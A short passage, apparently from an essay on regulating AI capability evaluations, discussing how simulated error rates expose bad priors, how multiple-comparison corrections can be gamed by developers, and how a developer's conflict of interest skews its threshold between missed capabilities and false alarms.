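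The most direct way to spot a bad prior is to simulate its error rates, as in the last column. If a simulation shows that a prior centred on 35% would miss nearly every model with an ability of 55%, a regulator can see the problem without having to judge whether the prior itself is reasonable.

Classical corrections don't remove the problem, because a developer can raise Bonferroni's pass mark by adding irrelevant tests. Greenland and Hofman advise readers of any dispute over multiple comparisons to ask who gains or loses from each method. They doubt that anyone can do more to resolve such disputes than show how the results change under different assumptions about goals, values and stakes.

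The same conflict of interest affects how a developer weighs misses against false alarms, because a delayed release mostly harms the developer and a missed capability would mostly harm other people. Suppose a miss does nine times as much total harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. The developer's cut-off would then be 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 53% instead of 10%. A regulator that sets the prior but lets the developer choose how to weigh the two errors would therefore still get too many misses.
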